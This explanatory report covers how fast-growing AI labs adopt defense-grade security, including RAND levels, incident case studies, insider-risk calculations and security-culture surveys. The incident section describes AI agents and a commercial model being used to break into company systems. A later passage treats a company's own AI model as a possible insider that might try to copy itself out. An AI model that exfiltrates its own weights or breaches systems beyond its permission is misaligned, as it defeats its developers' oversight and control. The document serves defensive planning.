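# Moving Fast-Growing AI Startups from Open Engineering Culture to Security Culture

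## What an AI startup changes when it adopts defense-grade security

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Not many years ago, both were small groups of researchers. In a group like that, almost everyone can read almost everything, and people talk freely about their work, including with friends at other companies. Both companies now hold assets that foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal. Defense-grade security is a loose name for the practices that armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors use against such services, including background checks, guarded rooms and rules on who may know what. A startup that adopts these practices has to change its software, its offices and what its staff consider normal when they handle a document, answer a colleague's question or talk at dinner.

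Some AI companies are already tightening security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining in November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights.

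### How an open startup works

When a startup is four people in a room, each can see what the others are doing. Their documents, chat channels and code repositories are open to all of them, mostly because nobody has had a reason to close anything. *The Rise of Transparency* (Pike, 2026) describes how founders then turn this accident into a belief that everything should be open by default and that adults do great work if they have the context. Pike thinks this works pretty well.

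Openness is useful at a startup, especially in research. At a typical open startup, a new hire can search years of chat on the first day, copy the main codebase, and read the argument behind a design decision without finding the person who made it. A team that posts a failed experiment in a public channel saves another team from repeating it. Many machine learning bugs don't stop a training run but leave the model slightly worse than it should be. The more people who can read the code, the more likely someone is to notice these bugs.

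Open startups have other habits too. Employees read work messages on their own phones and take calls in cafés, and companies hire quickly. Researchers move between rival companies and stay friends with former colleagues. Dario Amodei, for example, worked at Google Brain and then ran research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

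Growth makes all of this harder. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about fourteen months at OpenAI, saw it grow from 1,000 to 3,000 people in roughly a year. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quotes his comparison of the early organization to Los Alamos, a group of scientists and tinkerers who then happened to produce a hugely popular consumer app. According to NDTV's *Pretty Workable*, French-Owen described projects that start from the bottom up and sometimes collide, and a company that runs on the chat program Slack, where he received perhaps ten emails while he was there. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* lists what he said breaks at that speed, including internal communication, reporting lines and hiring. When a company triples in a year, at least two thirds of its staff are new, so a rule that everyone may read everything, which was harmless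 when everyone knew each other, now gives access to a couple of thousand near-strangers.

### What there is to steal

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. A thief still needs computers to run it on and some knowledge of its structure, but can skip the enormous cost of training. The size of the weights helps the defender. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual starting point on the subject, puts frontier models at terabytes of storage. A company can keep files that big on a few guarded servers and watch for large transfers. Most researchers never need to read the raw numbers. They need to run or adjust the model, and they can do that through software that gives them no way to copy the file. Protecting weights therefore requires a fairly simple habit of leaving them where they are and working through the approved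 interface.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better or cheaper models, and they are much harder to protect. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that many of them are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up about this kind of asset, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that the same training recipe can sit in code, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it, which gives a thief several ways to get it. Experts at the team's workshop said that an idea on the scale of the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

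The two thefts also benefit the thief differently. Stolen weights provide one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Better methods are worth a lot. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The habits that protect methods concern what researchers say to former colleagues, where they take calls and what they put on conference slides.

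Customer data is the conversations, files and code that users hand over. It belongs to them, and they are the first to suffer if it leaks. New data arrives constantly, and staff sometimes need to look at it, for instance to trace a fault or investigate abuse. Engineers make a habit of opening a record only for a reason they could state, not copying it to a laptop to make debugging easier, and deleting what the work no longer needs.

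### What defense-grade practice asks of a researcher

Vetting is a check on a person's background before they get access. It ranges from light screening of new hires to a government clearance or equivalent, which can involve questions about money and foreign contacts and a long wait before the real job starts.

Least privilege means that each person and program gets only the access their work requires. A researcher who used to have access to the whole codebase now requests the parts a project needs, and loses that access when the project ends. Need to know applies the same idea to information, and it affects social life more because it covers conversation as well as files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a progression that starts with teams informally keeping sensitive work to themselves. Companies later create formal compartments, each with a codeword, a list of authorized people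 and its own nondisclosure agreement. At the strictest stage, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. They admit that this last rule fits AI research badly, since researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

Under two-person approval, nobody can open a store of model weights or take other sensitive steps alone. When a training run fails at night, an engineer who could have fixed it in ten minutes has to wake a colleague for approval first.

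The most sensitive work happens in controlled rooms. In the stricter versions, staff leave phones and other personal devices outside, the room has no wireless internet, its walls block sound and radio signals, and someone screens people as they leave. As security tightens, the startup limits working from home to a few approved addresses and then bans it. At the top level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues even list on-site living quarters.

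The duty to report is probably the strangest of these practices to someone from a startup. Staff must report security risks, such as a lost laptop or an odd message from a recruiter. Stricter regimes extend this duty to personal relationships, and they also limit foreign travel and require a review of what staff publish or post.

OpenAI staff could work on a project only if they had clearance for it. Before the release of the o1 model, only cleared colleagues could discuss it with the people building it, The Decoder reported, citing the Financial Times. Some staff found the limits close to unworkable. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* repeats the remark and reports that the company later refined the system. The complaint comes from one anonymous person, but it describes a specific problem, compartments with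 badly drawn boundaries, that a company can fix by redrawing them.

Specialists disagree about how much of this is worth doing. Among the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed and shielded rooms justify their cost, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states. Both sides of the debate over lost productivity mostly agreed that strong security is needed and that it slows work considerably. They disagreed over whether a given company's secrets are worth that loss.

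### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND sorted defenses into five levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker they can likely stop, so that a company can specify how much security it needs. Each level includes the measures of those below it. The people, time and money in this list are RAND's rough estimates of the attacking operation's resources.

- SL1 stops amateurs, such as one person with some skill, a few days and up to $1,000.
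- SL2 stops most opportunistic professionals, such as one capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- SL3 stops criminal syndicates, on the scale of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and also insiders.
- SL4 stops most standard operations by leading state agencies, on the scale of 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, on the scale of 1,000 specialists with years to work and up to $1 billion.

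An insider is anyone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who may misuse it or be coerced or deceived by others. The scale doesn't cover insiders until SL3, although RAND points out that they are among the biggest risks to a company at SL2. A startup can therefore follow every industry best practice and still depend on the good faith of everyone it has hired.

The wording for SL5 is weaker than for the other levels ("could plausibly"). RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require government help. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to set a standard for SL5 while keeping companies productive. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, though this is an outsider's estimate.

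Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to algorithmic secrets, and say a company might reasonably aim for SL4 on its weights but only SL2 on those secrets. They say the first two levels have little effect on staff. People notice SL3, because personal devices are removed from research work and software monitors for unusual behavior. SL4 and SL5, which are what "defense-grade" means in practice, are likely to reshape how the whole organization operates.

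### Culture, policy and technical controls

*Cyber security culture principles*, published in 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines security culture as a shared understanding among staff of which security habits are normal at work and which ones people value. This understanding sets expectations about how people behave and deal with each other, which affects how well they collaborate, trust and learn.

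Culture in this sense differs from policy, which is what the written rules require, and from technical controls, which determine what the systems permit. Suppose a research team shares one password for the tool that tracks its experiments. The policy forbids shared passwords, and everyone on the team has signed it. The culture is that a friendly colleague gives each new hire the password within the hour, and anyone who refused it would seem difficult. A technical control would replace the shared password with a separate hardware key for each person.

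That often means the control is working, but it can also mean that staff have found a workaround, a way of getting the work done by avoiding a security rule or tool. If a new account takes a week to approve, for example, the team may share one logged-in laptop, and no one will report it if everyone thinks it is sensible. Staff are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, which is one reason NCSC's *The cyber security culture iceberg* (2025) recommends involving people from across the business in drafting them.

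The NCSC holds that security improvements only ever work if the culture supports them. That seems too strong for model weights, since a server with no export function keeps the file in place whatever the staff think of the restriction. But it is close to right for algorithmic secrets, because software can't stop a researcher from telling a friend about them at a party. Experts at Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as the highest-priority threat. The team also counts careless talk and conference presentations among the major risks that technical controls alone cannot address.

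### The tasks in order

A company making this change first has to judge how much security it needs, against which attackers and for which assets. Then it has to assess its current culture and keep measuring it as the rules tighten. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff early what they want from a more secure workplace and how stricter protocols would affect the work they choose to do.

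Next, the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting systems and data, needs the authority to stop work, and the other leaders have to put security first even when that means missing a deadline. With that backing, the company can make safe behavior the default, so people don't have to remember it. It can hire security staff, some of them from intelligence and defense, and place them inside research and product teams. There they work alongside security champions, who are engineers and researchers who spend part of their time on their own team's security. The company then trains everyone else. After that, it takes on the most delicate job, changing what people share with each other at work and with friends outside the company.

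The remaining task is to pace these changes so that staff keep cooperating. A company can't simply start measures in the order it will need them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure facilities and a supply of cleared staff can take years to build, so a company that expects to need SL5 has to begin on them long before the accompanying rules apply to anyone.

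## Judging how much security a growing AI company needs

Secure buildings and staff with security clearances take years to arrange, so a company has to choose what level of security to aim for before it knows which attackers it will face. It can base that choice on past security incidents at similar companies and on calculations about its own growth. Few incidents are on record, and some of those were break-ins by friendly researchers who then reported what they had found.

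### What has gone wrong so far

Early in 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's products and technologies. OpenAI told its employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting that April, and also told its board, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Hack Exposes Employee Forum, Raises Broader Security Concerns* (2024). It didn't tell the public because, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and seemed to be an individual without government ties. The New York Times first reported the breach in July 2024.

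The hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, and ITPro reports a belief that no algorithms or training data got out. Whether that is true of algorithms depends on what counts as one, since anyone who reads a forum where researchers discuss a new method learns some of it, even without the code. Employees were in the habit of discussing sensitive work in a place where a single breach exposed the whole conversation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a program manager who has since left OpenAI, was among the employees who worried about the company's security and saw implications for national security.

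Anthropic's troubles in the spring of 2026 began with its own mistakes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists two from March. A wrong setting in its web content management software revealed information about an unreleased model, Mythos Preview. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. Both look like failures at the last step before publication, where a check by a second person takes little effort.

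The more serious incident began on April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Next Web reports that Anthropic offered the model only to selected organizations because it could carry out cyberattacks. A handful of people in a private online forum got access that same day and were still using it regularly two weeks later, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the access. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for hacking, and Anthropic said it saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor's environment.

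The group could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could still shut them out. The failure was in controlling who used a login. The contractor's employee was an insider with legitimate access, and a password doesn't stop an insider from letting friends in. A hardware key tied to an approved machine makes it much harder to share access. Two weeks of regular use also suggests that nobody was watching the account very closely.

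In July 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to take over several OpenAI employees' accounts and then reach an internal code repository. They first exploited a bug in the software behind OpenAI's public help forum, then a weakness in OpenAI's login system (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI needed to separate the two systems more firmly so that a flaw in the forum could not lead to staff accounts.

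In the autumn, the alleged threat was an insider. On September 30, an OpenAI team that sweeps rooms for listening devices found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives often discussed confidential research and strategy. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) describes the FBI's allegations against an OpenAI engineer. The FBI says the engineer had used a productivity tool, presumably an internal one, to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and where leadership met. The engineer allegedly returned to check on the recorder on October 5, when it was already gone, and left a bag containing a similar device in another room at about the same time. The FBI arrested the engineer on October 9, and in November the Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.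 OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

If the allegations are true, the failure came from a habit common at open startups, where any employee can see who is meeting where and walk into the room. Forlini also sees the return visit as a continued breakdown. That may be a little harsh, since OpenAI was coordinating with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation, and it isn't clear which restrictions on the engineer were in force by October 5. The team's sweep did find the recorder, within days if the FBI's dates are right, and few startups employ anyone to do such sweeps.

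In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than twelve hours. The agents were working under a program in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they exploited third-party tools for sales, human resources and IT, and through them reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

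The two companies disagree about how much this matters. In its draft report, Cathedral calls it a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger a very advanced organization. Anthropic replies that Cathedral overstated the national security implications, broke some of the program's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it accessed only the absolute minimum of data. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's reporting, adds Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic says the researchers saw some business contacts and basic account records, but no customer conversations, AI system code or weights. In a statement quoted in Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says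 Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026), Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

Both companies have a stake in how serious the result looks. Cathedral sells security tools to governments and companies, so it gains if the result is alarming, while Anthropic would benefit from a minor one. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, who read the draft at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, Stamos thought the researchers had found a major problem. He also thought that outside applications connected to company systems are a hard problem everywhere, but that Anthropic could have handled them better. Anthropic's reassurance is mostly about model weights. One would expect to find algorithmic secrets in Slack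 discussions of advanced models, and the company's list of what stayed safe is much less reassuring about those.

### What the record can and can't tell a company

None of these intruders needed an intelligence agency's budget. They used a contractor's login, a help forum and sales software, and the alleged listening device in the conference room carried the brand of an ordinary electronics supplier. The office systems that held chat and meeting notes were also much easier to reach than the systems that hold models. It would therefore be a mistake for a company to spend its whole security budget on protecting its model weights.

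No company in these cases has reported stolen weights. The least clear case is Fireworks, which runs AI systems for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions in October 2026. In the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and from there obtained datasets and "other AI-related data", a phrase that could include weights.

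The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that nobody has tried, or even that nobody has succeeded. Researchers who want credit publish their break-ins, and criminals often reveal themselves by demanding money or selling what they took. A state that had copied a model would have every reason to keep quiet, and the company might not know. Even when a company does know, the public may wait, as it did for over a year after the OpenAI intrusion. The record therefore shows which ordinary defenses fail, but says very little about how often the most capable attackers get through. (For insiders there is one well-documented case, the theft of AI trade secrets from Google.)

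### The arithmetic of growth

A company can partly make up for the thin record by counting its own people. Suppose that each person with access to some asset has a probability p of being a harmful insider in a given year, and that these probabilities are independent. The chance that all n people are harmless is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one harmful insider is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table uses an illustrative value of p = 0.1%, or one person in a thousand per year. Nobody has measured the true rate at AI companies.

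| People with access | Expected harmful insiders per year | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.15 | 14% | 1% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18% | 2% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 | 78% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 95% | 80% |

A startup that trusts everyone will probably get through any one year without someone abusing that trust when it has 150 people, but almost certainly won't at 3,000, roughly the size OpenAI had reached when French-Owen left. The risk grows with headcount even if nobody's character changes, which is worth telling staff who hear new restrictions as an accusation. If the company of 3,000 gives only 200 of them access, the yearly chance of abuse falls to 18%, close to what it was when the whole company was small.

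Cutting access from 3,000 people to 1,500 halves the expected number of harmful insiders, but only lowers the chance of having at least one from 95% to 78%. To keep that chance under 5% in a year, the company could give access to no more than 51 people. The chance also grows over time, so a group of 200 has a 63% chance of including at least one harmful insider over five years.

Two-person approval protects much better when the access list is short, as the last column shows. With 200 people on the list, there is about a 2% chance in a year that it includes two harmful insiders who could approve each other's requests. With 3,000 people, the chance is 80%, though the two would still have to find each other.

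All of this assumes that each employee's risk is independent of the others', which is probably false. A foreign service that recruits one employee can use that person to approach others, and a bitter internal dispute can turn a whole team against the company at once. If the average risk per person stays the same, this clustering makes it less likely that the company has any harmful insider, because the cases are concentrated in a few years. But it makes those years much worse, and it especially weakens two-person approval, since the colleague who approves a request may have been recruited through the person who makes it.

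The formula also assumes that p is the same for everyone. Attackers target people who have the access they want, so the 200 who keep their access become more attractive targets once the other 2,800 lose theirs. If that tripled their individual risk to 0.3%, the chance of at least one harmful insider would be 45% rather than 18%. Restricting access would still be worthwhile, since 45% is less than half the figure for open access. At a p of 1%, the chance is 87% even for the restricted group, and the company has to catch misuse as well as limit access.

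The count of possible insiders should include more than a company's own employees. The contractor's employee in the Mythos case would not appear on Anthropic's payroll. Someone who falls for a convincing fake message helps the attacker without meaning to, and that surely happens to more than one person in a thousand per year. Software accounts should be counted too. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also treats a company's own AI models as possible insiders, since a model with access to internal systems might try to copy itself out.

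### What companies have promised

Most frontier companies have published something about the security they intend to have. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, describing how they will manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such efforts remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

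The usual approach is to tie security to what a model can do, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. If a model reaches the framework's top threshold of dangerous capability, called Critical, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, even if the company never releases the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports the principle but finds the details vague or missing. It also points out that some models used only inside the company may never go through the tests that would show they had reached the threshold.

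The essay's main concern is these internal models, with some reason. They include "helpful-only" versions, which researchers train without the usual refusals so that they can test what the model is able to do, and models that a safety team has deliberately trained to misbehave in order to study how they do it. Someone who steals a helpful-only version doesn't have to strip out safeguards, as they would with a public model. So a company that bases its security on the risks of its public products may not protect its internal models well enough.

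*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies list every model they run internally and sort the list automatically to decide which ones need a full risk assessment. The assessors would consider what the model can do, which internal systems it can reach, and what would happen if someone stole it or tampered with it. Any internal model that poses more risk than the company's leading public one would by default get stronger protection, which could hold off the attackers RAND assigns to SL4. The paper suggests that training data and algorithms might go on the same list. This is a sensible first exercise for a startup, and most of it requires only staff time. Many companies would probably find that they have more models, and more copies of them, than anyone had realized.

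### Where outsiders place the companies now

The essay's estimate is roughly SL3, but its qualifications are more informative than the number. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes one SL4 measure, which is that the company's machines run only approved programs. It also describes limits on how much data can leave the company's network. SL4 requires hardware to enforce such limits, and Anthropic enforces them in the network, so the essay counts this as progress toward SL4. At an illustrative cap of one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes more than eleven days, which gives defenders time to notice, but the cap doesn't protect algorithmic secrets.

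Some of the incidents are hard to reconcile with an SL3 rating. SL3 is supposed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, yet a contractor's login was apparently enough to access Mythos Preview, and a months-old startup reached Anthropic's Slack. According to the essay, Anthropic's blunders show a low baseline. The most likely explanation is that security levels vary within a company. Its weights may sit behind SL3 defenses with some SL4 parts, while its chat, vendors and meeting rooms are well below that. A single rating for the whole company hides these differences, so a board that is given one should ask which asset it applies to.

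The levels have also become harder to interpret since RAND wrote them. RAND described attackers by their people, time and money, based on what those resources could achieve in 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. Three people with a commercial AI model got into OpenAI staff accounts, and Cathedral's agents needed less than a day. A far smaller team may now be able to carry out an operation that once took a team of specialists. A company that chose SL3 in 2024 because it feared only criminals should therefore check whether criminals can now do what it used to expect from states.

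### How soon to aim for state-proof security

*Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for companies to commit now to reaching SL4 or higher, with timelines and public progress reports, on the grounds that attackers are improving quickly and a stolen model could speed up cyberattacks or help someone start a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues give some support to the worry about pandemics. They note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company cannot add such safeguards to a stolen copy running on someone else's servers.

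Some people in the industry think even this kind of plan fails to address the real problem. An Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September 2026 criticized the company for relying on ordinary commercial software and said technology this dangerous should not originate in a private company's Slack, according to 凤凰网. A senior US official who had seen Cathedral's findings was also alarmed, and told the Post that if a startup that young could get in, China might not be far behind. Cathedral did not reach the model weights, however, which makes the official's warning less persuasive.

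The case against moving that fast is mostly about what a company would give up, and the essay concedes much of it. Its author warns that security designs that ignore the people who must work under them will only lead to more inertia, and sees powerful incentives to do little beyond the status quo. Research time is a bigger obstacle than money. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion that February, but a company that falls behind its rivals while it builds shielded rooms may lose the lead it was trying to protect.

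The disagreement depends on how likely a serious theft is and whether strict compartments would prevent it. As a rough calculation, if the cost of training halves every eight months, the trend that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a secret method that halves it is worth a lead of about 35 weeks. Suppose that strict compartments slow research by a tenth, or about five weeks of progress a year. In purely competitive terms, they are then worthwhile only if they prevent a theft of that size that had at least a 15% chance of happening each year. Someone who thinks foreign intelligence services are already inside the company will readily believe that they do, while someone who thinks most secrets leak anyway as researchers change jobs will not. Both the 35-week lead and the slowdown of a tenth are uncertain estimates, and the calculation leaves out any harm to the rest of the world.

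Locking down weights, by contrast, slows most researchers very little, and the loss from a theft could be enormous. This is a good reason to set a higher security target for weights than for algorithmic secrets, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do. A company can also therefore start securing its weights before it settles the argument about open conversation.

Openness also has a benefit that this calculation misses. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that internal models already get little or no outside scrutiny. The company's own staff are therefore best placed to notice if a model is behaving strangely, and each compartment reduces the number who can look. A company that restricts access to its riskiest models should decide at the same time who else will examine them, and give some safety researchers access even though each additional person adds to the insider risk.

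As a compromise, the essay proposes applying stricter rules to the riskiest internal models first, as a pilot for the rest of the company. The rules would initially affect only a small group, so the company could learn how burdensome they are before imposing them on thousands of people. Meanwhile, it would still have to fix ordinary weaknesses, for example by giving contractors hardware keys and properly reviewing which vendors' tools can read Slack. These measures make sense whatever one thinks about Chinese intelligence, and they would have stopped or limited much of what has gone wrong so far.

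## Measuring security culture before and during the change

A company that tightens its rules before measuring how staff handle security won't know later whether the rules changed anything. It may also spend months trying to change habits that were already fine. But culture is harder to measure than the number of laptops without the latest updates, because much of it is what people take for granted and rarely think to mention in a survey.

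### Models of security culture

Researchers in this field often borrow from Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist who described culture as having three levels: visible practices, stated values and unspoken assumptions. *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture* (Bach and Kaiser, 2026) illustrates these levels with shared passwords. The visible practice is that colleagues give each other their passwords. The stated value is their explanation, if anyone asks, that they need to share passwords to get the work done. The unspoken assumption becomes apparent only when a new employee gets an email that seems to come from a colleague and asks for a password. Because everyone at the company shares passwords, the employee sends it without wondering who wrote the message.

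A company has to measure each level differently. It can watch practices directly or find them in system logs, and it can ask people about their values. Assumptions are the hardest to measure because people don't notice their own, so the company has to infer them from long conversations or from how staff react to something unexpected.

The visible level can also mislead. *An approach to information security culture change* (da Veiga, 2018) lists a security policy, training and an incident reporting line among the visible signs of a culture. *Improving the information security culture through monitoring and implementation actions* (da Veiga and Martins, 2015) lists clear desks, shredders and escorted visitors. A security team can write or buy most of these in a few weeks without changing what anyone else thinks.

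The NCSC's six principles describe a healthy culture in more practical terms:

- Security supports what the organization is trying to do. For example, a security team that blocks an outside tool provides a replacement first.
- People feel safe reporting problems, and nobody punishes them for innocent mistakes.
- The organization adapts its security as risks change, and supports staff through the changes.
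- Social norms, including the unwritten rules about which shortcuts are acceptable, encourage secure behavior.
- Leaders take responsibility for how their own conduct affects the culture.
- Rules are easy to find and understand, and staff can tell which are compulsory and which are only advice.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC sets out how to build cyber safe cultures* explains bad norms with the example of staff who take confidential files home on a USB stick. Telling them to stop won't achieve much if they do it because they are under pressure to work at weekends. The NCSC's iceberg diagram illustrates the same idea, with visible behavior resting on things people can't see, such as trust, relationships, attitudes and expectations.

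The principles describe where a company should end up, but they don't include a way to score it. In *Creating the right organisational culture for cyber security*, the NCSC post that launched the principles, Kate R admits that security professionals are still learning how to approach culture and asks how they can get past visible behavior to its causes.

Survey researchers don't agree on what security culture consists of. *A systematic review of scales for measuring information security culture*, by Orehek and Petrič, found 19 different scales, ranging in length from two statements to 85. Eight treat culture as a single quality, and eleven divide it into dimensions, from three to more than ten. Management support, policy and training appear often. Only one scale has a dimension for incident reporting, and only one has a dimension for trust, although the NCSC devotes a whole principle to these.

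### What the main instruments ask

The Human Aspects of Information Security Questionnaire (HAIS-Q), from Australian defense and university researchers, has 63 statements about passwords, email, internet use, social media, mobile devices, information handling and incident reporting. They cover people's knowledge, attitudes and self-reported behavior. People rate each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the maximum total score is 315.

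McCormac, Calic and colleagues (2017), in *A Reliable Measure of Information Security Awareness and the Identification of Bias*, gave the questionnaire to 197 working Australians twice, about four weeks apart. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.88, so people who did well the first time mostly did well again. The average score rose slightly, from about 252 to 256. Only two people had received security training in between, but about 40 said the first survey had made them more aware of risks.

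A company that surveys its staff, trains them and surveys them again will probably see a small improvement even if the training is useless, because taking the first survey can itself raise scores on the second. The company can check for this by surveying a random half of its staff before the training and everyone afterwards. If the half that took both surveys scores higher on the later one than the other half does, the first survey probably caused the difference.

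The HAIS-Q measures individual awareness, which is only part of culture. A researcher could get a perfect score and still describe an unreleased training method to a former colleague at dinner. The score also reveals little about whether a manager would forgive that researcher if fixing a security problem made them miss a deadline.

A company can learn more about itself from the Information Security Culture Assessment (ISCA), which da Veiga developed with colleagues. Staff respond to 45 statements in nine dimensions, including leadership, trust, policies, change management and training. The company gets an average for each dimension, so it can see whether, say, people trust its leaders but rate its training poorly. da Veiga and Martins describe an international financial institution that used the ISCA four times over eight years. One sample statement is that the employee feels responsible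 for protecting the company's information. Few employees are likely to disagree with that, however they handle the information. It would help to read the results together with audits, monitoring and incident reports, as da Veiga suggests.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) offers a free online package called the *Security Culture Tool*, which the NCSC recommends. It consists of a workshop and three staff surveys, which a company can use in any combination. In the workshop, senior leaders discuss what kind of security culture they have and agree on the kind they want. One survey measures how often people do particular things, another measures their awareness of threats and their motivation, and the third measures how well they think the organization manages security. The company can compare groups' results on a dashboard.

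The main advantage of NPSA's tool for an AI company is that the company can add its own questions about habits most general questionnaires miss, such as how people handle model weights or what they discuss in cafés. The drawback is that these added questions are untested, and NPSA's public guide to the tool gives no reliability figures even for the standard ones.

Survey results would also be useful to an attacker, since they would show which teams ignore which rules. The outside developers who maintain NPSA's tool can read all the data in it, so NPSA lets organizations register under a code that hides their identity. A frontier AI company might still prefer to run the survey on its own systems.

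### Whether the scores mean anything

Orehek and Petrič checked the 19 scales against 16 criteria, such as whether a scale's developers had piloted the questions and whether enough people had responded. No scale met all of them. ISCA met eight of the twelve criteria for careful design, but earned only half a point out of four for validity and reliability. These ratings may be a little unfair, because a scale got no credit for tests that its developers had run but not published.

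The most serious gap is in criterion validity, the extent to which a score matches an outcome it should predict. A culture scale would have it if, for example, employees who scored higher caused fewer incidents. None of the 19 studies reported such evidence. A security chief who sees a rise from 3.9 to 4.2 on one of these scales therefore can't tell from that alone whether the company is safer.

One reason to doubt the scores is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Orehek and Petrič mention a study in which employees gave an average score of 4.7 out of 5 to the statement that staff of every rank could understand the security policy. Every other statement averaged above 4.3. If employees understood and followed their policies that well, companies would have far fewer problems with human error.

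The evidence for the HAIS-Q is somewhat better. Parsons, Calic and colleagues (2017) had 112 university students complete it and take part in a laboratory experiment on phishing, which means using a message to trick someone into giving up a password or running harmful software. Students with higher HAIS-Q scores did better in the experiment. This is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one habit, and engineers working to a deadline may behave differently from students in a laboratory.

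McCormac and colleagues tried to catch people who exaggerate by adding three false claims, such as that a safe password must contain the letter "v". People's answers to these claims weren't consistent enough to be of much use.

For a sensitive question, a company could try randomized response. Each person flips a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person did it. If 60% say they have shared a password, the coin accounts for about 50 of those percentage points. The other 10 come from the half who told the truth, so about 20% of staff have probably done it. The added randomness makes this estimate less precise. With 180 people, the margin of error is about 14 points in either direction.

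*Measuring the security culture in organizations* (2020), a review of 16 tools, also found none that was validated, widely accepted and usable across sectors. Most of the tools rely on numbers alone, and the review recommends adding other methods and borrowing from research on workplace safety, where good instruments are common. The nuclear industry already combines methods. *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), covers surveys, interviews, document review and observation. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre likewise advises that talking to employees and managers can show a company the state of its security culture (NCSC, 2025).

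### Cronbach's alpha and the problem with short surveys

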